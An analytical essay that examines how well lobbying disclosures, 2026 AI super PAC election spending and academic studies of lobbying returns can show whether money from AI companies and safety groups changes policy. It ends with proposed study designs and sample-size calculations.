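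Lobbyists in Brussels must register to get certain kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners and other senior officials, but there is no general legal duty to register. The European Commission publishes the dates and subjects of many of those meetings. An American LD-2 report names only the agency or house of Congress that was lobbied, so the European records are often better evidence of who met whom, while the American ones are often better evidence of how much money was spent.

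California's system is closer to the federal one. Organisations that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports with the state and list the bills and agencies they lobbied on. An employee generally counts as a lobbyist after spending a third of their paid time in a month communicating directly with officials, a higher threshold than the federal 20 percent, which also counts preparation. The state form separates spending on in-house lobbyists, payments to lobbying firms and other payments to influence policy, which makes double counting easier to avoid, but it does not give a sum for each bill. Organisations' positions on bills are easier to find than in Washington because legislative committees name supporters and opponents in their bill analyses.

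Other states disclose less. ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues, cites an analysis of one company's state filings in which 25 of 48 states disclosed no amounts. ICCR also wrote that Nvidia's $3.46 million in federal lobbying for the first three quarters of 2025 did not include state lobbying. That is wrong if Nvidia was already using Method C, as it did in 2026, because Method C requires companies to include state lobbying. In that case, adding the amounts in Nvidia's California reports to its federal total would count the same money twice, though the same calculation would be correct for OpenAI or Anthropic.

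California records campaign committees separately. OpenAI (2026) filed a statement there for the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a committee whose registered name identifies OpenAI as a sponsor. A company that uses Method A would leave money for a state campaign like this out of its federal lobbying total.

### Biosecurity filings

The same approach isolates very little biosecurity lobbying, because the federal list of issue codes has none for biosecurity. A lobbyist for a DNA seller might choose science and technology, homeland security, medical research or the budget, so a researcher has to search the free text. A search for "biosecurity" returns filings by farm groups, which use the word for keeping disease out of poultry sheds, and a search for "biosecure" returns lobbying on the BIOSECURE Act, a measure about contracts with Chinese biotechnology companies. More specific terms, such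 as "gene synthesis", "gain-of-function" or the name of a bill, produce fewer false matches but miss filings that mention only "research policy".

Even a lobbying report correctly matched to a policy issue seldom shows how much was spent on that issue. Danaher owns Integrated DNA Technologies, a major seller of synthetic DNA, and also makes diagnostic tests and laboratory equipment. Under House guidance, a parent company and its subsidiary generally determine separately whether they must register, but a parent that controls the lobbying may file once for several subsidiaries. If a report from Danaher mentioned synthesis screening, the group's total lobbying spending that quarter would be an upper bound on what it spent on screening. A report from a company that sells little besides DNA would give a tighter bound, although its lobbyists may also work on research funding or trade.

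Disclosure reports from scientific societies and universities are also evidence that a group lobbied on an issue, but they don't indicate how hard. The American Society for Microbiology lobbies on research budgets and antibiotic resistance as well as pathogen experiments. University associations also lobby on student aid, taxes and the overhead costs of grants. Gain-of-function rules may take up one sentence in a report on a dozen subjects.

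Lobbying money on the other side of these disputes is no easier to divide between AI and biosecurity. Legis1 describes filings connected with Coefficient Giving, which also funds biosecurity work. The filings list four lobbyists. The lobbying firm, Kyle House Group, earned $570,000 from 12 clients in a quarter, an average of $47,500 each. Even an exact fee for this client would not show how much went to pandemics and how much to AI.

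The registration rules also leave out more of the lobbying in biosecurity than in AI, because many of the people involved work for small companies or are individual scientists. If a DNA seller's chief scientist spends a tenth of her time lobbying, she is not a lobbyist under the 20 percent test, and the company has nothing to file unless someone else there meets the test. Professors who campaign unpaid against dangerous pathogen research are not lobbyists either, even if they meet with senators often. Talks with the White House science office about DNA screening count as lobbying contacts, but conversations with career staff at the National Institutes of Health about which experiments need review usually do not. A low total for biosecurity lobbying would therefore be weak evidence that companies, universities or their critics had made little effort to influence the rules.

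## Election spending by AI groups and what the 2026 results show

Super PACs report their spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law. These reports are more specific than lobbying forms because they must name the candidate each advertisement or mailing supported or opposed. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

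### Two networks

Most of the AI groups' election spending came from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation under a single federal framework that would override state AI laws. Public First, launched a few months later to counter it, supports stricter oversight and opposes overriding state laws.

Each network has a main committee and two affiliates, one for Democratic candidates and one for Republicans. Super PACs must name their donors, but each network also includes a non-profit that does not have to.

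The table gives independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Leading the Future's figures are as of late November and come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's tracker. Public First's figures are from 1 December and come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) for the Democratic arm and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) for the Republican one. The last two rows come from a report that NDTV Profit carried in early November.

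| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big, $18.5M | Jobs and Democracy PAC, $18.5M |
| Republican arm | American Mission, $16.3M | Defending Our Values PAC, $7.9M |
| Other committee | Building the Future, $2.5M | none |
| Non-profit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Independent expenditures in federal races | $37.3M | $26.4M |
| Total spending, as reported in the press | at least $54M | over $63M |
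| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 (two races uncalled) | 10 of 17 |

Public First spent more according to the press totals, but Leading the Future spent more according to the FEC records. The press totals probably include state races, gifts to other committees, and advertising by the non-profits. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California candidate for the House. The $63 million total for Public First also comes from the group itself. The FEC figures are better for comparing the two networks because both had to follow the same reporting rules.

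Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that Leading the Future's committees raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The network had announced over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference was probably pledges and gifts to the non-profit. Brockman later backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

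Public First's money is harder to trace. Its two party arms had raised about $29 million by the end of September, about $23 million of it from Public First Action, a non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors. The non-profit had raised $80 million by June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News put Anthropic's share at half, probably because the company gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the main super PAC.

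Anthropic barred the non-profit from using its first $20 million to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The condition matters less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a group's policy work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Voters can find out who paid for most of Leading the Future's advertisements, but not most of Public First's. Leading the Future also has a disclosure problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke FEC rules.

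Meta set up separate committees for state politics, including Forge the Future in Texas, Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, and two others holding $65 million between them. They had spent only $1.9 million by June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC launched that month to oppose the industry's groups, spent over $1 million against each of two House candidates, Jimmy Gomez in California and Aaron Flint in Montana. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that both lost.

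### The Bores primary

The networks' biggest contest was the Democratic primary on 23 June for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI, and Leading the Future had named him as its first target. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him. Public First spent $13.2 million for him, according to FEC-based figures in HR NEWS (2026), or about $15 million according to NDTV Profit. Fortune (2026) put the total from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this one.

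Bores lost to his fellow legislator Micah Lasher. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent, Bores 35 percent and Jack Schlossberg 11 percent.

Pro-safety groups spent $15 million supporting Bores, close to the roughly $18 million in spending that helped Lasher. That total included $8 million of attacks on Bores and $10 million spent on Lasher by a super PAC that former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported. Lasher also had the backing of Bloomberg, the retiring incumbent and the governor, so the attacks alone may not explain Bores's loss.

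Some of Bores's supporters concluded the opposite, that the attacks had helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favours regulation, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Piper (2026) made a similar argument in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, the day before the vote. Bores may well have gained from running against an unpopular industry, but he also had millions of dollars of friendly advertising, and the polls alone can't show which of the two caused his rise.

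The result changed little for AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. If Leading the Future wanted one fewer supporter of regulation in Congress, it got almost nothing for its $8.2 million. Bores believes the group wanted to make an example of him, and any evidence that this worked would have to come from what other legislators did afterwards.

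### The Graham race

The networks spent much less on the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that contested general-election races had received only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most to back Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

Published figures for its spending on Graham range from $2 million to $5.2 million. The lowest, from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, counts only American Mission's spending. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million for the primary runoff and general election together, while Stan gives $4.8 million from two committees. These two figures appeared a day apart, so one of them probably missed some filings. The best figure is Citation Needed's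 $5.2 million, from late November, because it covers both committees and includes later reports. At least $2.7 million of that total came from American Mission, since Building the Future spent only $2.5 million in the whole election.

In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". Andrews did use the issue, calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". But Democrats won across the country that night, including in places where few expected them to. The political scientist Jake Grumbach said in Bacon's podcast episode *Democratic “Moderation” Isn’t What Produced the Wave* that parties now rise and fall together in wave elections. Republicans backed by Public First also lost, including Rhett Marques in Alabama, whose primary campaign had received $960,000 from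 the group.

Building the Future also entered the race only in the final weeks, when the seat already looked in danger. Graham's difficulties attracted at least part of the money, so we can't conclude from her defeat that the money hurt her. Outside groups spent $60.4 million on South Carolina's general-election races for both chambers, according to PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026), so the AI money was probably only about a tenth of outside spending on the Senate seat.

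### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of the time and Public First's 59 percent. These rates mostly reflect which races each group entered. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 98 percent chance of winning, and 8 in even races. If its money has no effect at all, the expected number of wins is

40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5 = 39.2 + 4 = 43.2

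or 90 percent of the 48 races. Now suppose that the money is powerful and raises the chance of winning each even race from 50 to 60 percent. The expected total rises only to 44. Luck alone would typically move the total by one or two wins in either direction, so nobody could tell useless money from powerful money by looking at the win rate.

This is selection bias, which arises when groups spend mainly on candidates who were already likely to win, or mainly on the hardest fights. The example doesn't use Leading the Future's actual mix of races, but the group did put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The same pattern appears in the actual results of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite,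 but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

A win rate also doesn't measure what the winners do in office. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future helped in the Florida governor's race, endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, has called for federal guardrails. Voters may not know they were choosing a position on AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an American Mission advertisement that promoted a House candidate as a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI.

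Public First's victories are weak evidence of influence for a different reason. Its winners include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado and would presumably have supported regulation without its help, so its money changed policy only if it got them elected. That is more plausible for Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI and narrowly won her primary after Public First spent over $1.6 million on her, although the narrow margin doesn't prove that the money decided the race.

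### The deterrence argument

Election money could still influence policy if it frightened legislators who were never attacked. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says Leading the Future meant to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation. On this view, the group succeeds if lawmakers decide not to introduce bills, and it can do that without winning many races or even spending most of its money. It also doesn't have to frighten every lawmaker, since 41 senators can block most bills.

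Leading the Future had more than $51 million in hand in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). That would have paid for six attacks as large as the one on Bores. Suppose that 24 legislators lead on AI bills, and that an attack cuts a legislator's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. If the group picks its six targets from the leaders, each has a one in four chance of being attacked, which lowers their chance of re-election by an average of 2.5 points. If it picks them from 240 legislators who merely vote for the bills, the average drop is a quarter of a point. The threat of attack should therefore discourage legislators from sponsoring AI bills before it changes how they vote.

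A researcher could test whether the attack on Bores deterred other legislators by tracking the same legislators before and after it. If it did, vulnerable legislators, meaning those who expected a close primary or planned to run for higher office, should have sponsored fewer AI safety bills afterwards than colleagues who were retiring or had no serious opponent. The gap should be largest for bills that Leading the Future opposed, and small or absent for bills on other technology issues. In roll-call votes, vulnerable legislators who had supported AI rules should have switched sides or missed votes more often than their safer colleagues. If vulnerable legislators sponsored and voted as before, deterrence was weak or absent.

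Public opinion makes the test harder. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do more harm than good. That opinion gave legislators a reason to sponsor more AI bills even if the election spending frightened them. Comparing the two groups of legislators removes only part of this problem, because those who fear a close race also listen more carefully to voters. The new Democratic majority in the House will also affect which bills reach a vote.

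Events after the Bores primary suggest the threat became less credible. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to repeat such an attack, according to a press article reposted by Encode AI. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told reporters after the election that members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI money. But he has an interest in saying so, and a legislator who quietly dropped a bill would have little reason to announce it. Pro-safety money could deter people too. Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose candidates backed by the AI industry, so the same test should cover legislators who favour overriding state laws.

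## Statistical studies of whether lobbying money changes policy

Companies choose which bills to lobby on, just as super PACs choose which candidates to back, so selection bias is a problem here too. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013), a review of earlier studies, found that organisations lobby more when an issue is prominent and they have a lot at stake. Comparing lobbied bills with other bills therefore largely means comparing important bills with obscure ones. Such comparisons will overestimate lobbying's effect if companies mostly lobby where winning is easy, and underestimate it if they mostly lobby where winning is hard.

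*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) followed 538 energy policies through the 2007–2008 US Congress and recorded whether the main energy companies and trade associations lobbied for or against each one.

| Who lobbied on the policy | Policies | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in these groups | 78 | 0% |
| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% |
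| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% |
| Both sides | 167 | 13.8% |

Lobbyists on both sides probably turned up when a policy had a real chance of passing, so the gap between the first and third rows is weak evidence that lobbying works. Congress passed an even larger share of the policies that had opponents as well as supporters, and opposition is unlikely to have helped them pass.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues randomly chose 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington, followed them over 1999–2002 and interviewed the key advocates. According to Kang's summary, lobbying generally had a very small effect. Groups with more resources did somewhat better when defending the status quo. Choosing issues at random kept the researchers from studying only famous fights, but the spending itself was not random, so the results are still correlational.

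There are good reasons to expect defenders of the status quo to have an advantage. Suppose a bill must pass five stages and has a 70 percent chance at each, which gives it a 17 percent chance overall (0.7⁵). Supporters who make one stage certain raise that to 24 percent, while opponents who block one stage reduce it to zero. Opponents can also point to the unknown consequences of a change. The federal government has no binding rule on most AI questions, so the status quo helps companies that want none. The positions reverse when the industry seeks to preempt state laws by statute, because it then needs a new federal law and its opponents only have to stop it.

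### Lobbying and tax bills

The simplest remedy for selection bias is regression with controls. The researcher measures other things that could affect the outcome, such as a company's size and profits, and compares outcomes among companies that are similar in those respects but lobby different amounts. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) applied this method to US companies with public financial statements and found that those that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower effective tax rates (tax as a share of profit) in the next.

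Comparing this year's lobbying with next year's tax rate helps, because the later tax rate cannot have caused the earlier lobbying. But a company's plans could have caused both. A company that intends to build a factory may lobby for an investment credit and then claim it, and it would have paid less tax even without lobbying. Researchers can control for such plans only if they can measure them.

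The estimate is also implausibly large. Richter and colleagues report that a 1 percent increase in lobbying spending lowers the tax rate of the average company that lobbies by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Doubling a budget takes about 70 successive increases of 1 percent, so even at the low end, a company that doubled its lobbying spending would cut its tax rate by 35 points, the entire federal corporate rate at the time. The study is better evidence that lobbying and lower taxes are correlated than of how much a dollar of lobbying reduces a company's taxes.

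A more famous figure comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009), which found that companies gained $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for a tax holiday, a return of 22,000 percent. The holiday, part of the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, let companies bring foreign earnings home for one year at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of the usual 35. According to a press report in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*, 93 large companies spent $283 million lobbying for the provision and saved more than $62 billion. The drug maker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved over $2 billion.

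Alexander and colleagues had unusually good data, since companies disclosed the savings in audited accounts. But dividing savings by spending gives the return on lobbying only if the tax holiday had no chance of passing without it. If the lobbying raised the chance by one percentage point, the expected gain was 0.01 × $62 billion = $620 million, or $2.19 per dollar spent. That return of 119 percent is still high, but it is about 1/185 of the published figure. The savings estimate is probably too high as well, because without the holiday many companies would have left the money abroad and put off paying US tax on it.

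The lobbying for the tax holiday also succeeded, and the return on one successful campaign doesn't show what companies usually earn from lobbying. Mazza said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) that nobody knew whether the return was typical. A story on the research by WFIT (2012), a public radio station, noted that some companies probably lose money on lobbying. Dividing the value of the SB 1047 veto to OpenAI by the company's lobbying costs would have the same flaw.

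### Outside events

Other studies use an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much a group lobbies but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a lobbying firm closes because its founder dies. Its university clients then spend $100,000 less on lobbying than similar universities and receive $300,000 less in federal grants. If the closure affected grants only through lobbying, each dollar of lobbying brought in $3 in grants.

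In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) used instrumental variables to study universities' lobbying for earmarks, sums that Congress directs to named recipients. Kang objects that they assumed a university would get no earmarks without lobbying, which may overstate the return, and that they ignored competition between universities for the same money.

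Good instruments for lobbying spending are rare. De Figueiredo and Richter cite research on 38 states in which lobbying spending rose by 19 percent during budget periods, which states fix long before anyone drafts a particular bill. Budget periods are still a poor instrument, because writing a budget takes up legislators' time and so would affect which AI bills passed even without any lobbying.

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) uses a better source of variation, a natural experiment, to study a narrower question. It follows 1,113 former congressional staffers who became lobbyists, in half-year periods from 1998 to 2008. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost a connection to someone in power but kept their skills and their knowledge of Congress. The paper compares them with lobbyists whose former employers belonged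 to the same party and chamber and stayed in office.

The lobbyists who lost a senator generated 24 percent less revenue, or about $182,000 a year for the typical member of the sample. (The 24 percent is a coefficient on the logarithm of revenue, equivalent to a fall of about 21 percent.) Their revenue showed no clear trend before the senator left, though it should already have been falling if weak lobbyists had simply tended to come from the offices of weak senators. It fell in the next half-year and was still about 20 percent lower three years later.

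Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also found that lobbyists lost more revenue when the departing politician was powerful. Revenue fell 36 percent when the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee and 35 percent when a departing House member sat on Ways and Means, the two committees that write tax law. They found no effect when the politician served on neither a tax committee nor an appropriations committee.

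So clients pay for access to particular politicians, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that this gets clients better policy. They think their results favour theories in which connections matter over Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory, in which expertise should be enough. That inference is weaker than the main finding, because a lobbyist's former boss is usually an ally, and Hall and Deardorff expected lobbyists to work with allies.

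Investors also seem to think lobbying is worth paying for. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* found that companies that spent more on lobbying relative to their size lost more stock market value around the time Congress tightened the lobbying rules in 2007. But investors and lobbying clients can both be wrong about whether lobbying is worth the money.

### How a tiny effect can pay

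Kang had no good instrument and used a structural model instead. This kind of model describes mathematically how each group decides what to spend, and the researcher then finds the values that make its predictions fit the data. Kang grouped 42 large companies and trade associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Kang analyzed individual policies, meaning the parts of a bill that each deal with one issue. A study of whole bills would have recorded a defeat for the solar industry when an energy bill containing a solar tax credit failed, even though Congress put the credit into the 2008 bank bailout, which passed.

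The chance that a policy passes, p, depends on its chance without lobbying, π, and on what each side spends:

p = (π + b₁F) / (1 + b₁F + b₂A)

F is the lobbying effort of the coalitions in favour and A is that of the coalitions against. Each coalition's effort is its spending raised to the power 0.29, so 45 times as much money produces only three times the effort. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how effective each side is. By Kang's estimates, a lone supporter who spends $3 million raises a policy's chance of passing by at most 0.05 percentage points. A lone opponent who spends the same lowers it by up to 1.2 points, but the margin of error includes zero, and the gap between the two sides can disappear under a different formula. On average, all the lobbying on a policy changed its chance of passing by 0.054 points.

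Kang nevertheless estimates that the coalitions earned returns of 137 to 152 percent. The coal coalition spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth $802 million to it. A return of 146 percent on that spending is a profit of about $425,000, so the lobbying must have brought in about $717,000 in total, or 0.09 percent of $802 million. Because the stakes were almost 3,000 times the spending, a change in probability of less than a tenth of a percentage point was enough to produce that return.

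An effect this small can't be detected by comparing passage rates. Reliably distinguishing 8.4 percent from 8.454 percent would take about four million policies in each group, and Kang had 538. The estimate gets its precision from the model's assumptions, most importantly that each coalition keeps spending until its last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. With diminishing returns, the earlier dollars must then have brought back more than a dollar each, so the model almost guarantees a good average return. With an exponent of 0.29, a coalition's expected gain is about 1/0.29, or 3.5 times its spending, before subtracting the model's fixed cost of starting to lobby. If companies overspend out of habit or fear, the true return is lower.

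Kang could check one part of the model against outside data. In the sample, 27 policies authorised a stated amount of federal spending, mostly for renewable energy, averaging $736 million. The model's estimate for policies that directly affected the renewables coalition was $770 million. The similarity makes the estimated stakes more credible, but it does not test whether companies spend the right amount.

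The results also cover only policies that had been introduced. Lobbying can affect what goes into a bill or keep an idea off the agenda, and Kang warns that the estimate excludes these effects. This is a large gap for AI, since several safety groups helped draft SB 1047 and a company's lobbying may be most effective before a bill is introduced.

### A climate bill with much larger stakes

Meng and Rode (2019) estimated a far larger effect in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*. They studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill passed the House in 2009 but did not pass the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

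Meng and Rode used stock prices to estimate how much each company would gain or lose if the bill became law. DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019) explains that this let them identify winners and losers without relying on companies' own statements. Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying. The researchers applied a model of competing lobbies to the spending and concluded that expected losers had lobbied more effectively than expected winners. They estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion.

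The $60 billion is an expected loss, calculated by multiplying the 13-point change in the bill's chance of passing by the law's benefit, about $460 billion. It depends mostly on the assumed damage from emissions. The 13-point estimate is also less certain than it looks, because the bill failed once and nobody can observe whether its chance of passing had been 55 percent. EmLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, an account of the research by Meng, lists other common explanations for the failure, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

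Meng and Rode's estimate is about 240 times Kang's average, partly because the two studies cover different kinds of policy. Waxman-Markey was a close contest with enormous spending, while most of Kang's policies were obscure and never reached a vote. If a policy has a 55 percent chance of being enacted and opponents spend $700 million against it, Kang's formula gives a fall of 3 percentage points when one coalition spends all the money and 7 points when four coalitions share it equally. This calculation accounts for much of the gap, although it applies the formula far outside the range of its data and wrongly puts all the money on one side.

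Both studies found that opponents get more for their money than supporters, and Baumgartner and colleagues' interviews suggest the same. This agreement is more convincing than any single estimate. If the pattern holds for AI, a safety group that wants a new rule would need to spend more to have the same effect as a company that wants to stop it.

Studies of tax savings make lobbying look more effective partly because they measure a different kind of benefit. A tax break for one company may have no organised opponent, and it can be added to a large bill that will pass anyway. Its size can also vary, so lobbying can partly succeed. A law that regulates a whole industry attracts opponents and publicity, and it either passes or fails. An AI company seeking a narrow exemption for its own product is closer to the tax case, and one seeking preemption is closer to the case of industry-wide regulation.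 Evidence that companies can win exemptions cheaply therefore doesn't show that spending on lobbying can win preemption.

### Designing a study of AI bills

All of these studies concern taxes, energy, climate or the lobbying business itself. A similar study of AI should analyze individual provisions, such as a duty to report incidents or a liability rule, rather than whole bills, because provisions move between bills. When Kang ran the energy model on whole bills, the estimated effect of lobbying was nearly three times as large. Congress considers too few AI provisions for such a study, so most of the data would have to come from state legislatures.

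The outcome would be whether a provision became law in any bill by the end of the following session. Waiting longer may add little. Of the 493 energy policies that failed in 2007–2008, Congress passed only two over the next four years, both after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A useful second outcome would be whether the provision got through committee, which happens more often and comes before most of the publicity.

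Because lobbying disclosure forms don't divide spending by bill, a researcher would do better to record whether AI companies lobbied on each provision than to guess how much they spent on it.

The hardest part is finding a source of outside variation in lobbying. The export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 are a flawed candidate. They gave the company's lobbyists an emergency to deal with and presumably left them less time for state bills, but they may also have changed what legislators thought of Anthropic and of AI. A change in the fate of those bills would therefore be weak evidence of lobbying's effect.

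Departures of legislators offer a more promising test. Some state legislators have former aides who now lobby for AI companies, and when such a legislator dies, retires or reaches a term limit, the companies lose a connection. The legislature also loses that person's vote and knowledge, so these departures should be compared with those of similar legislators who have no former aides in AI lobbying. Suppose that provisions the companies support pass 8 percent of the time. If that rate falls to 5 percent in committees that lose a connected legislator and to 7 percent in those that lose an unconnected one, the estimated effect of the connection is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points.

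The researcher should run the same comparison on technology bills that AI companies ignore. If those bills also fared worse after connected legislators left, something other than AI lobbying was responsible. Term limits have a drawback because companies can anticipate them and build new connections beforehand. Deaths are harder to prepare for but much less common.

### How many bills it would take

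Suppose 5 percent of AI bills pass without company support and lobbying raises this to 6 percent. That would be a big effect by Kang's standards. A researcher who wants 80 percent power, meaning a four in five chance of detecting the effect if it is real, at the usual 5 percent significance level needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

bills in each group, or about 16,300 in total. If the states considered 1,000 AI bills a year and companies supported half of them, collecting the data would take 16 years.

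The actual number of bills needed would be higher because their outcomes are not independent. Legislators copy one another's bills, and one committee chair can block many of them. If bills came in clusters of 20 and the outcomes within a cluster had a correlation of just 0.05, the required sample would nearly double. The design based on departures would need an even larger sample, since few legislators have former aides who lobby for AI companies. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' sample covered lobbying firms in every industry for eleven years, yet only 88 lobbyists in it lost a connection to a senator.

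Large effects can be detected with fewer bills. If lobbying doubled the passage rate from 5 to 10 percent, about 430 independent bills in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A few years of state bills might therefore confirm or rule out the idea that AI companies routinely get their way, but would not rule out a one-percentage-point effect worth billions of dollars.

A handful of bills is too small a sample for researchers to reliably detect anything but a very large effect of lobbying. With ten lobbied bills and ten others, and a normal passage rate of 5 percent, lobbying would have to raise the rate to about 70 percent for a researcher to have a four in five chance of detecting the effect. SB 1047 failed in California and the RAISE Act became law in New York, but the two states also had different governors, bills and local industries. Listing more such cases, with the spending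 on each, would not show whether the money affected the outcomes. A claim that lobbying killed SB 1047 needs evidence from the history of that bill.

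## Field experiments on legislators

In a field experiment, a group that wants to contact legislators lets a researcher choose at random which ones it contacts. This removes the selection bias that affects studies of lobbying spending, because receptive legislators will on average be equally common among those contacted and those not contacted. If the votes of these two sets of legislators differ by more than chance can explain, the contact must be the cause. Each legislator also counts as a separate observation, so a researcher can learn something from a single bill.

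### Donors and access to Congress

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment conducted with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. CREDO asked each of 191 House offices to meet about a dozen local members who had given to political campaigns. The representatives all belonged to one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar records. In each group, one office chosen at random got an email describing the members as "local campaign donors", and the other two got one describing them as "local constituents". Neither email claimed that the members had given to that particular representative.

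| Most senior person who met the group | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Deputy chief of staff, legislative director or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donor label made little difference to whether an office granted a meeting, and the five-point gap in the last row could easily be chance. (One sentence in the article gives these shares as 56.7 and 51.6 percent, but those are the shares of offices that granted no meeting.) The label did affect who attended. Of the 64 offices that heard about donors, 12 sent someone senior, compared with the three or four expected at the rate for constituents. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 200 times. Still, the finding rests on eight or nine extra meetings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

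The offices may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations. In a summary for a general audience, they argue that big donors must get far better access than these ordinary ones did. That is likely, but they didn't test it, and people who have given millions to a super PAC presumably get meetings in other ways than by emailing a scheduler.

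Other experiments found no donor advantage. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) describes two laboratory studies by the political scientist Michelle Chin, in which 69 and then 96 congressional staffers filled in mock schedules. The staffers favoured constituents, but a requester's link to a political action committee made no significant difference. Staffers who know they are in a study have a reason to look impartial, so the field result deserves more weight. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, tested whether local governments in five states favoured donors who requested public records, and found no evidence that they did. But officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, so they have less room to do favours than when donors request meetings.

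### Emails and calls from constituents

In an experiment published in 2009, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University and a coalition for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire tested whether emails could change legislators' votes. According to Magee, Bergan randomly divided 120 of the more than 400 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's supporters emailed only one group. The emails significantly increased support in two key votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an increase of 20 percentage points after an average of three emails per legislator, although a footnote gives 12 points.

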